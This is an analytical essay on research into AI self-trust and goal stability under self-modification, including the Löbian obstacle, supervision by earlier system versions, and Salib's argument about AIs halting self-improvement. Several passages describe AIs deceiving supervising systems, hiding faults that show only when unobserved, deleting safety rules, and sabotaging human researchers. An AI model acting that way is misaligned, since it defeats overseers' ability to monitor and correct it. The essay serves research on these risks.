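Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Fallenstein about this figure in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She said that an error rate below one in 100 billion would be sufficient for a 99% chance of success, but not strictly necessary. It is sufficient even if the errors are not independent, because a billion risks of that size cannot add up to more than 1%. A higher rate can be enough, depending on how the errors are related.

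For example, suppose every change relies on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong. Then the goal has a 99% chance of surviving, whether the system makes one change or a billion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains that proof attracts him because it avoids a separate risk with each self-modification, not because he expects absolute certainty. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, every theorem is true, however many the system uses.

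The risk could also shrink as the system gets better at checking its own work. If the first change has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal and each later change has a tenth of the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1.2% no matter how many changes the system makes. Almost all of that risk comes from the first few changes, which people might be able to inspect. However, nobody has shown that the risk would fall this way, and a more capable system may also make changes that are harder to check.

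Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested controlling the total risk with a *martingale*, a tool from probability theory. In one version, the planner keeps a danger score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it has lost its goal for good. It makes a change only if the expected score afterwards is no higher than the current score. For example, at a score of 0.01, it may accept a change that is equally likely to move the score to 0.02 or to 0. Starting from 0.01, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1, however many changes the planner makes.

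Fallenstein called this a similar but more flexible answer to the question of how much risk each step can carry. She said a builder would still need extremely high confidence in most of the steps. The martingale also doesn't supply the danger score, so the planner must already be able to estimate how a change affects the risk to its goal, which is the hard part.

### Tens of changes or billions

Christiano, who helped refine the early tiling work, doubts that a goal has to survive anything like a billion changes. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that errors are not catastrophic while people still do most of the work of designing AI. Once AI does most of it, a few changes are enough to make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each, for example, multiply efficiency by more than 13 (1.3¹⁰). He concludes that even the most extreme case involves "tens"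 of changes.

His conclusion holds even for much larger gains. It takes 27 improvements of 30% to make a system a thousand times as efficient, and 79 to make it a billion times as efficient. The goal has a 99% chance of surviving 79 changes if each has an error rate of about one in 8,000. If a billion equal changes produced the same billionfold gain, each would improve the system by only about two millionths of one per cent.

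Designers could collect many tiny improvements and install them together. Christiano estimates that waiting for a 30% gain before installing anything would slow progress by less than 25%, and probably by much less. Suppose designers can add 1% of a system's current efficiency each day. If they install every gain immediately, they reach 30% in about 26 days. If they save the gains up, the system stays at its old efficiency in the meantime, so they need 30 days and progress is about an eighth slower.

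Batching edits does not by itself remove the places where an error could occur. A package that improves the planner by 30% might contain ten thousand edits, and any of them could affect the goal. Christiano replies that this doesn't make failure overwhelmingly likely, because ordinary software updates also consist of many small features, and the failures of related changes are highly correlated. He is right that one cannot simply multiply the risks of related edits. But people usually notice and repair a failed software update, and the argument about goals concerns errors that nobody repairs.

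Christiano thinks errors of that kind are rare. To do lasting damage, an error must change what the system is optimizing while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, so that the system can conceal the change. An accidental error is unlikely to do both. If a typo made the planner value scans, for example, customers would complain within days.

This is convincing for mistakes that engineers make by hand. It is less convincing for genetic algorithms and other methods that keep whatever scores well, because they discard variants whose faults show up in the test and keep those with hidden faults. A planner that values scans only when nobody is checking the deliveries would survive such a test. Christiano's answer to the worry about a billion changes is therefore weakest for the crude methods that Yudkowsky's argument starts with.

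### What testing and supervision can supply

Suppose the company wants evidence that its method of changing the planner corrupts the goal less than once in 1,000 changes. If it tries the method about 3,000 times and finds no corrupted goal, it can be 95% confident of this. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion trials. Testing is therefore a realistic source of confidence if tens of changes matter, but it can't be enough on its own if a billion independent changes do. In both cases the company has to be able to recognize a corrupted goal, and the trials have to resemble the changes it will make later.

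Christiano would add supervision to testing, with earlier versions of a system monitoring their successors. If a successor is only slightly better, its predecessor can evaluate its arguments and finished work. A successor trying to deceive its supervisors would presumably have to calculate when deception was worthwhile, and the supervisors could monitor that calculation. He also thinks one unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervisory systems fail at once.

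If three supervisors each miss a corrupted goal one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they share a blind spot, all three may miss it one time in ten. Christiano's reply therefore relies on failures being correlated across related changes but largely independent across supervisors. Both may be true, but earlier versions of the same system are likely to share blind spots, so builders would need supervisors that work in different ways.

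He also thinks that builders could hand the whole problem to a system that reasons as well as people do. In his view, self-trust is a special case of ordinary reasoning under uncertainty, so such a system would be as good as humans at judging whether a design is reliable. Early research would then be valuable only for the time it saved. Builders can delegate the problem if the first self-improving systems are good at engineering and share their builders' goals, but if those systems are crude optimizers, there may be no trustworthy system to delegate to.

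### The argument for proof

Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013) started a debate about the standard of confidence. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote that theoretical discoveries often come much later than they could, and gave the work of Christiano and colleagues on self-referring probabilities as an example. In the comments, Steinhardt questioned MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem, and Christiano and Fallenstein both replied.

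Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and each other's behaviour reasonably well without formal proofs. Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment in which an exact emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent by making billions of mostly small changes to itself, with only careful human reasoning to decide which changes are safe. She expected that the emulation would either go ahead and end up with very different values or stop functioning, or realize that it couldn't be confident enough and not make the billions of changes. The only way she knew for a human to become confident enough in most of the changes was to use formally verified proofs.

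The emulated Steinhardt who stops in time has kept his values, so the benefit of proof would be that he could continue improving. The thought experiment also assumes billions of changes. If he needed only 79, careful reasoning combined with testing might be enough.

Steinhardt also described how a program could avoid the difficulty. When replacing its method of choosing actions, the program can pick a replacement that is easy to analyse. It might divide all possible situations into a limited number of classes and list which classes can lead to which others. A simple procedure can then check the whole list. More generally, the program could require a proof of safety for every proposed change. Some safe changes would have no such proof, but he didn't consider that a serious restriction.

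Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from this rule. A programmer can prove that a loop will end because a counter falls by one each time, but can't study the millionth successor this way, because a much smarter program will have built it on principles the programmer doesn't understand. The programmer instead has to argue that each program builds only safe successors. The first program has to argue the same way about its own successor, which is where Löb's theorem applies.

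Steinhardt found this argument too abstract and asked for concrete examples. His experience with AI and software verification suggested that the obstacle would not matter. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models. She said she could not describe a realistic self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle, because she could not describe any general AI that acts in the real world. She asked whether he expected some form of reasoning to be more like human reasoning than like logic, and still safe enough for self-modification. He said this was essentially his view. She thought it possible but not very likely.

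Christiano took a position between them. He agreed that nobody had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and found this gap interesting. But he was happy for an agent to form justified beliefs about other programs in any way it could, including by generalizing from experience.

Fallenstein has a better argument for proof, and it doesn't depend on the number of changes. In Muehlhauser's interview, she points out that an early rewrite must still work after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can test it under those conditions beforehand, because the test would require the same resources. Even if the planner changes itself only ten times, last month's deliveries may be poor evidence of how the tenth version will behave in a situation no earlier version has faced.

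Proof can cover untested situations, but only where its assumptions hold. Fallenstein would have the AI prove how its code behaves on an ideal computer, then use probabilities and error correction to deal with real hardware. Such a theorem gives no assurance in situations where the formal statement of the goal no longer matches what the builders wanted.

Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly because it takes a lot of computing and people need many hours to write a correct specification. Fallenstein expected future AIs to manage it, since builders could design them to represent their reasons for trusting a piece of code in a form close to formal proof, but this was a guess about systems that did not exist. She accepted a looser standard for parts where the AI can recover from a mistake, such as image processing, but wanted the strict standard for the code that checks whether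 later rewrites will follow the same goal.

Even Fallenstein didn't expect builders to use the theorems directly, but hoped, as MIRI did in 2015, that the insights would carry over. This weaker claim is easier to defend but hard to test, and it gives less reason to think the results will help with goal stability in particular.

### Reasons that do not depend on the number of changes

Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that tiling results about probabilities can be strong enough, and he would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. (Some work on the older approach continues. Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) suggests that a program could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly, though Payor expects the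 method to be brittle.)

In Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to work on tiling with him, he gives these reasons for the research:

- It could show when AI systems will want to preserve properties that matter for safety.
- It could show when people are justified in trusting an AI system.
- It could serve as a model of *corrigibility*, which here means that an AI does not interfere with the decisions people make about it.
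- It could help researchers judge theories of decision-making, by ruling out those that an agent would abandon if it could rewrite itself.

None of these reasons requires a billion changes, and the research could matter even if an AI never modifies itself. Demski argues that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are effectively fighting it, because they have to make sure it never gets the chance. Suppose the company programs its planner never to send a van through a school street, and the planner would delete this rule if it could. The company then depends on its access controls for as long as the planner runs. If the planner would choose to keep the rule, a lapse in those controls does less harm.

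The reasons also go beyond goal stability as MIRI described it in 2013. A safety rule or a willingness to accept correction differs from a goal, and a system might keep one while losing the other. Ruling out bad theories of decision-making could also help with capability, since an agent with a better theory may make better decisions.

Demski expects tiling results to take a long time to become realistic enough to yield concrete, non-obvious advice. He also thinks researchers could solve the clearest open problems without learning much about when people should trust AI, because those problems assume the AI's values are completely settled.

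His more recent plans reflect this. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a 2026 page for applicants to a research training programme, says his recent work aims to clarify when humans can justifiably trust AI. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski places most of his hope in Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a theory of concepts. He wants to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still works when a system changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. This matters for stable goals because a goal may depend on such concepts. For example, a planner that aims for "the right door" has to decide what its goal means if most customers start collecting their parcels from lockers.

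One objection to Demski's programme is that builders could avoid the problem by leaving part of the system unchanged. A commenter on his call preferred to assume a fixed top level, such as a learning algorithm that never changes, while everything below it could become very powerful. This might make it easier to show that the system will end up with desirable properties. The commenter thought current deep learning was closer to this arrangement than to a system that rewrites itself completely.

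Demski answered that if nobody knows which algorithms a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. The company might lock the planner's learning algorithm, and the learning could still produce a part that plans to write a replacement. Studying what the system would eventually settle on isn't enough either, because an interesting learning system takes too long to settle. The commenter thought that good guarantees about the whole system would also have to show that such parts were too limited to start improving themselves, but Demski asked how anyone could ever become confident of that.

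A fixed top level removes the Löbian obstacle, as a fixed proof checker does, as long as every change passes through it. It also has to govern any program that the system writes and runs on another computer, or the system could create a successor without changing its own top level. Careful builders might accept this restriction if it reduced the system's capability only slightly. Otherwise, they would be back in Yudkowsky's race against less careful rivals, and a theorem that let them relax the restriction would be worth having. Nobody has measured how much capability the restriction would take away from a system that can redesign itself.

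## The case that the results serve capability in general

If a theorem let careful builders relax such a restriction, everyone else could relax it too. The mathematics of self-trust does not depend on the goals being good, so some people suspect it mainly advances AI as a whole.

### Any goal will do

The derivation showing that the route planner cannot approve an equal successor used G(b) to mean "action b leads to every parcel reaching the right door on time". No line of the derivation depends on what G is about, so Löb's theorem would block the approval in the same way if G(b) meant "action b leads to a scan of every parcel" or "action b leads to the deletion of every customer's photographs".

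The repairs are just as neutral about goals. With the symbol κ, the planner could prove that installing a successor keeps parcels safe for κ days. The same proof works if "no parcel goes missing" is replaced with "every parcel gets a scan", provided that every parcel also gets a scan on the day of the installation. The method excludes some goals, but only because of their form. It can't handle "somebody presses the button eventually", whatever the button does. The tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues works with any table of expected utilities, and logical induction doesn't involve goals. Christiano describes the problem MIRI is working on in equally neutral terms, as building an agent that "rationally pursues some goal" and still pursues it after modifying itself.

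A solution would therefore be available to any builder, for any goal, but this alone doesn't show that it would add capability. A method for preserving any goal is still a method for goal stability, and systems that use it may be no better at achieving anything. The argument also needs the premise that AI systems would be less capable without the results.

As Yudkowsky argued, the premise that a planner must approve each rewrite is false for the least careful builders, since a genetic algorithm makes changes without that approval. But a company that requires a proof for every rewrite may badly need the results.

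The difference disappears if one looks at agents instead of their builders. An agent that plans ahead has the same reason to protect its goal, and the same difficulty judging a successor, whether its goal is good or bad. This may matter for capability in two ways. Perhaps no AI can be very capable without the ability to judge successors, in which case research on that ability is AI research. Or perhaps AI systems would refuse to improve themselves unless they could judge their successors.

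### Judging a successor as ordinary estimation

Christiano's essay supports the view that judging successors is part of being capable. Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and can estimate any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we can. A is considering a plan that would create another agent, B, so it needs to estimate how well things would go if B existed. If A is as good at this as people are, its estimate won't be predictably too high or too low, so A will give B's existence the right weight. The argument is the same whether B is a new design or A itself after learning something.

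Suppose the planner gets 90 of every 100 parcels to the right door. It expects a candidate to manage 95 if the candidate shares its goal and 20 if it doesn't. If the planner puts the chance of a shared goal at 98%, it expects 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 20 = 93.5 correct deliveries and installs the candidate. If it puts the chance at 90%, it expects only 87.5 and stays as it is. It could decide whether to rent another van in the same way, and neither decision requires an axiom about trusting itself.

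Such estimates involve logical uncertainty, and Christiano agrees that nobody fully understands how to reason under it. But he expects developers either to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or to leave it for such an AI to solve.

This makes early work on self-trust redundant rather than dangerous. If ordinary AI research will produce the ability anyway, a theorem can at most make it available sooner, for both safety and capability. Anyone who fears leakage has to show that a lack of self-trust is holding AI back now, or will be before ordinary research solves the problem, and Christiano claims neither.

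Logical induction partly supports his view, because its form of self-trust follows from a general standard for predictions, without a special axiom about successors. However, the algorithm came out of MIRI's safety research, so it doesn't show that ordinary AI research would have produced it.

The argument depends heavily on how good A's estimates are. People have never had to judge a mind much more capable than their own, so an agent that does this as well as people might still do it badly. Choosing among many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the planner's estimates are typically off by about 2 parcels in either direction. The candidate that looks best will then look about 5 parcels better than it is. To correct for this, an estimator has to know how large its errors are, including the rare and disastrous ones.

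### The objections Christiano answered

Christiano discusses three reasons stable self-improvement might be an important safety problem after all, one of which is that self-modification requires very high confidence. He isn't worried that an AI would be too careless, because an AI with our values and accurate probabilities would balance reliability against efficiency as we would want. He takes more seriously the worry that it would be too cautious and fall behind less careful rivals. Most of his answer concerns testing, supervision and the number of changes, which came up in the case for stable goals.

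Christiano also considers whether a safe design and a dangerous one might differ by a single programming error. He answers that builders can choose a safe design where any designs between it and a dangerous one either don't work or are obviously harmful. The company could, for instance, avoid a design in which one wrong digit makes the planner value scans instead of deliveries. He adds that subtle bugs are most troublesome when an attacker is searching for them, and AI design generally has no attacker.

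Another objection is that builders can't leave standards of reasoning to the AI, because in designing it they decide, at least implicitly, which reasoning it will accept as valid. If they leave out a pattern that people accept, the AI may regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. The omission could then be permanent, and the system might reason well about everything except its own behaviour.

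Christiano replies that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. People have argued about the rules of logic and changed them to fit the facts. They trust themselves because of their experience of being right, not because of an axiom. He grants that it may be unclear how a system learns to treat a pattern of reasoning as evidence, but he suspects researchers must solve this anyway to build a human-level reasoner.

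This reply works better for a system that learns than for one that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory T, since the latter can't adopt a new axiom just because it predicts well. The procrastination paradox is also a problem for this reply. A reasoner that judges its patterns of reasoning only by their predictions could keep believing that somebody will press the button later, because that prediction never visibly fails.

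The remaining objection is that self-improvement could be a good test case for understanding reasoning in general. Christiano agrees, although he doesn't think this is MIRI's motive. In his view, an agent should treat its own judgments like those of wise peers, as evidence that new information can override. If the planner learns that it gave a road a 49% chance of being open, and also that the road is open, it should believe that the road is open. He handles self-referring sentences the same way. An agent that learns it gave 49% probability to "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability" should start believing the sentence.

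Christiano concludes that techniques for "licensing" successors are not promising unless they improve an agent's predictions. By this standard, the method with κ achieves little, because it lets a prover install successors without improving its forecasts about parcels. An agent that estimates consequences doesn't need permission to install them. Logical induction does better, because it is a theory of prediction, and better predictions help with almost any goal. So a result that passes Christiano's test probably contributes to capability. But the test measures only what the agent gains. A theorem could also give people grounds for trusting a system, as Demski hopes, without improving the system's predictions.

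### Removing a brake

If AI systems would otherwise refuse to improve themselves, a solution to the problem of self-trust could make them more capable by removing that brake. Salib gives the fullest argument that such a brake exists. (Salib first posted the paper in May 2023 and Lawfare published it a year later. The 2026 copy is a reprint.)

Salib describes an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector then starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. Giving both AIs the same goal might not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they become rivals for metal.

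The maker could instead connect both AIs to a single objective function, the part of the program that scores results during training. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. He cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

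The paper-clip AI may likewise have come to value bending metal. Training a successor with the same objective function might produce an AI that values casting metal, because casting makes more paper clips. The first AI would see this as a disaster. It also can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because it would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters.

According to Salib, whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to do so, to recognize the risk, and to align an improved version with its own goals.

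| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement, recognizing risk, alignment | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognizing risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognizing risk before the other two | Waits until it can do both of the others | Low |
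| Alignment before the other two | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks that AIs will by far most likely become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Most people can understand why AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a while at roughly human level, at least if the AIs can control it. They might sabotage human researchers to stop them from building something better. He also points to GPT-4, which could explain the risks but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

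If a solution to the problem of trusting successors were published, an AI could learn how to align a successor before it was able to build one, and would then have no reason to wait. Salib argues that a world where alignment comes before self-improvement would be safe, because alignment would be easy enough for people to solve as well. But an AI might solve the problem only for its own goals. It already has a goal and only needs to keep it, while people also need to make sure the goal is good. Results about goal stability could therefore help the AI more than they help people.

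*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, disagrees with Salib. It argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. But it says they may not change in ways people would like, as when a serial killer becomes more intelligent and disciplined.

The theorems on self-trust would remove only a small part of the obstacle Salib describes, however. His paper-clip AI avoids building a successor because training may give the successor a different goal, and because it can't read its own goal well enough to pass it on. Neither problem comes from Löb's theorem. To use a proof about its goal, the AI would first have to write that goal down, so a method for reading goals from a neural network would help it far more. The theorems would help most if an AI had its goal explicitly in its code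 and required proof, which is the kind of careful design MIRI was studying.

The brake may also be weaker than Salib thinks. Commenters on the shorter version that Salib posted on a forum objected that an AI can improve itself without designing a successor. It could use faster processors, run more copies of itself, learn more about the world or train narrow AIs as tools. One commenter compared this to connecting a calculator to one's brain, and thought such safe improvements could make the AI clever enough to prove riskier ones safe. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform an AI's abilities.

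Another commenter suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and return to a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that the new version would want to preserve its new goals, so it wouldn't go back. This is a good answer if the new version is in control. If the old version keeps control while it tests the new one, it can restore the backup whatever the new one prefers, as long as it notices that the goals have changed.

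### What researchers judged about misuse

In 2020, Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The list included agent foundations, the study of basic definitions and theorems about agency, which covers much of the work on self-trust. He gave it 3 out of 10 for helpfulness but 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest of any area. He calls the scores "entirely subjective".

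Critch considers the area fundamental to AI safety and ethics, but also open to misuse. He expects society to carry out some AI-related operations at least a million times. To be even 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid disaster, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each. Understanding agents could help make operations that safe, but it could also help advertisers control public opinion or help someone build a powerful decision-making system that threatens human survival.

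He says fundamental theoretical results are hard to communicate even on purpose, so he doesn't conclude that researchers need to be very secretive. He recommends applying such results to areas such as interpretability, fairness and accountability, and says that using them to speed up machine learning in general is "not obviously good". His assessment covers decision theory, game theory and bounded rationality as a whole, so it doesn't show that self-trust theorems in particular are easy to misuse.

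In *2018 Update*, MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would stay inside the organization unless somebody explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to questions about openness, and reported MIRI's worry that publishing could speed progress towards an unchecked superintelligence.

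That worry was only one of MIRI's reasons for the new policy. MIRI also said that it was in a hurry, that outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas, and that it would rather do research than explain it. Its researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they could share ideas with colleagues without first considering how each one might affect capability. The policy let them postpone that check until somebody wanted to publish.

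MIRI was unsure whether its work would advance capability, and explained why by comparing it to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers. If one part of a route takes 20 to 25 minutes and the next takes 10 to 12, the whole route takes 30 to 37. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't speed up the calculation, and MIRI would want to publish insights of this kind as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI thought insights like those of probability theory could eventually advance capability, though this would matter less if deep learning was already close to producing general AI.

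Parametric polymorphism looks more like interval arithmetic, since it allows certain proofs without making any search faster. Logical induction is closer to probability theory, because it is a general account of how to form beliefs. MIRI published it in 2016, after what a board member described as a paranoid effort to make sure it "wasn't dangerous".

The 2018 policy didn't stop MIRI from publishing work on self-trust. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall, but also lists public results in agent foundations, including Eisenstat's solution to a version of the tiling problem for logically uncertain agents. MIRI explicitly withheld the technical details of a newer programme, begun in 2017, that included a search for an alternative to *gradient descent*, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train today's neural networks.

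While working on the new programme, Soares also found what he called a solution to the original tiling problem. He promised a paper, which MIRI still listed as forthcoming in May 2019. He said he was spending little time writing papers, for the same reasons that led to the new policy. Those reasons ranged from haste to caution, so the delay doesn't show that he considered the result dangerous.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the non-public research that had excited him most had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI also said that most of its other research was nondisclosed by default, so outsiders can't check whether the unpublished results would have made AI systems more capable.

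## The case that the results have helped neither

Leakage is possible only if the results contain something builders can use, and some critics doubt that they do. These critics think the theorems describe idealized reasoners, which differ so much from trained neural networks that the theorems can't help make those networks more capable or their goals more stable.

Suppose the delivery company plans its routes with a neural network trained on ten million past deliveries. The network is a long list of numbers, which the training program adjusted until the routes came out well. No line of code states the goal. The network doesn't prove anything before it sends out a van, and the engineers decide when to replace it. The theorems on self-trust are about agents that have an explicit goal, work out how well a successor would serve that goal, and decide whether to install the successor. It is hard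 to see which part of the network such a theorem would describe.

Most of the published criticism comes from people who fund or do safety research, so it is much more about reducing risk than about capability.

### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk among other causes, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months. Its four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who was on its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

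| Subject of the paper or result | Area | Reviews by advisers or staff | Outside reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A proof checker that reasons about its own proofs | Reflection | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal prediction for hard computations (unfinished draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Probabilities that respect logical relations between sentences | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Predictions that pick up patterns when results arrive late | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
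| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | None |

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the output was about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That period runs until 2036, and deep learning is still the leading method.

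Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. It called its judgment about risk "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

The review is weaker evidence about self-trust than about MIRI's theoretical work as a whole. Only the paper on the proof checker, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection, and it was the one that impressed its outside reviewer. This reviewer estimates in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer adds that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself.

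The review also didn't address whether the work would make AI systems more capable. One adviser touched on this when discussing the paper on logical relations, which defines a standard that a program's probabilities should eventually meet. The adviser thought the standard had more to do with "the strength of the model" than with safety. A program can miss a pattern and still be safe if it reports its uncertainty, while one that meets the standard can be dangerous, because the standard allows it to be certain of something it hasn't proved as long as it would eventually correct itself.

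The paper would not have made a real system stronger either. An outside reviewer noted that its algorithm takes double-exponential time. If a problem of size n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 10 takes about 10³⁰⁸. The reviewer also suspected that no program could work out in general how close an early answer was to the final one. The reviews of this paper therefore support the answer "neither".

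Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He argued that a computable theory of ideal reasoning, however slow, was progress because earlier theories were impossible to compute. He also described the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty, because a system has to find the action that scores high on some function measuring how good the world will be. If he is right, a practical theory of logical uncertainty would make AI more capable, even if the slow algorithm in this paper did not.

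### Objections to the choice of papers and reviewers

MIRI thought the review had given too much weight to papers that mattered mainly as steps towards something else. Before the reviews came in, Soares had estimated a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would rate the paper on logical relations "good", and an 8% chance for the paper on late results. He was interested in the two papers because the obvious ways of meeting their respective requirements were incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and mostly reasonable, but said logical induction made it more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been steps in the right direction.

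The selection also left out work closer to self-trust. Soares submitted a paper that used reflective oracles to show how agents can reason about their equals, and he gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. He later said Open Philanthropy excluded it because it did not meet other criteria. Logical induction, which includes a theorem about self-trust, got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. But Soares's predictions were not very reliable. The paper on the proof checker did best, though he had given it only a 10% chance of a good review.

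A better selection of results might have changed the verdict on MIRI's progress, but the worry about neural networks would remain, because the omitted results also describe idealized reasoners.

A commenter on Dewey's later assessment also objected that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured a safety approach based on it. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to the AI company OpenAI, where two of the four worked, it did not appear to consult anyone similarly likely to be critical. Another commenter answered that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and then moved towards machine learning. Open Philanthropy reported that he tended to be the adviser most optimistic about MIRI.

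The advisers' shared background could have led them to overestimate deep learning, but their expectations have held up well so far. It could also have made them too quick to conclude that a theory about ideal reasoners can't help people who train neural networks, and the success of deep learning doesn't settle whether it can.

### Systems that rely on rules of thumb

Two advisers considered whether the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. One expected AI systems to use logic where it helped but to rely mainly on rules of thumb, and doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic would affect them. This adviser expected proof-based AI to arrive much later, if at all, and thought there were easier ways around the obstacle. Engineers could use a finite chain of theories, or build the system from modules and let it replace any module with one that kept certain simple properties.

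The other adviser agreed with Christiano that a system reasoning with probabilities can learn how reliable it is from the same kinds of evidence people use. This adviser also expected engineers to train systems to reason well and then test whether they did, without ever having a theory of how the systems reasoned. But the adviser thought anyone who considered the matter closed had probably not engaged seriously with the other side, and rated the paper about as promising as other proposed safety research.

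Soares conceded that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and agreed that a principled probabilistic reasoner would probably avoid the obstacle, since people usually manage to trust themselves. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into a theory, and used logic because mathematics had no better language for statements such as "this program outputs 7". He said that MIRI had tried a modular design and quickly found that it didn't solve the problem, and that a finite chain removes the symptom without explaining the cause.

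He argued that heuristics don't remove the problem, because an approximation of a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either. A neural network might, for instance, learn to leave difficult parcels for the next day because its later decisions have usually been good. If it applied that rule every day, those parcels would never leave the depot, just as the button is never pressed in the procrastination paradox, even though the network doesn't use a theorem prover.

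However, a trained network may not approximate any ideal method, and training could correct this habit once somebody noticed the parcels. The theory would be most useful for faults that testing is unlikely to reveal. Such faults are possible, but Soares did not identify one in a working system.

Yudkowsky expected even less of the mathematics to reach real systems directly. In comments that Soares attached to his own reply, Yudkowsky wrote that the complicated parts of MIRI's results would not carry over to real AI. He expected the benefit to come mainly from stating problems clearly enough that people could see they were unsolved, and later from the simple ideas at the centre of the solutions. He thought gains in safety could take a long time, so their absence by 2026 doesn't refute him.

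### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of MIRI's attempts to give complete and principled descriptions of how an agent should reason and decide. Vingean reflection was one of several topics in that work. He gave such descriptions roughly a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He gave the work about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build AI that does what people want, if it matured and they did little other alignment research. After accounting for the alternatives, he reduced this to about 10%.

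Dewey's main reason was the lack of precedents. He had not found a single case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain, repair or design a real one. AIXI comes close to having such a set. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which no real machine could do. He did know of two very accomplished machine-learning researchers who said AIXI had inspired their work. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but that this was a much weaker case for the research than MIRI's. Such inspiration would also do little to show that the research helps keep goals stable, since ideas that inspire machine-learning researchers can just as easily make AI more capable.

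Dewey acknowledged that the precedents might be missing because few people had tried. He also suspected that practical approximations could lose the properties that made the ideal version attractive, though he had not gathered evidence on this.

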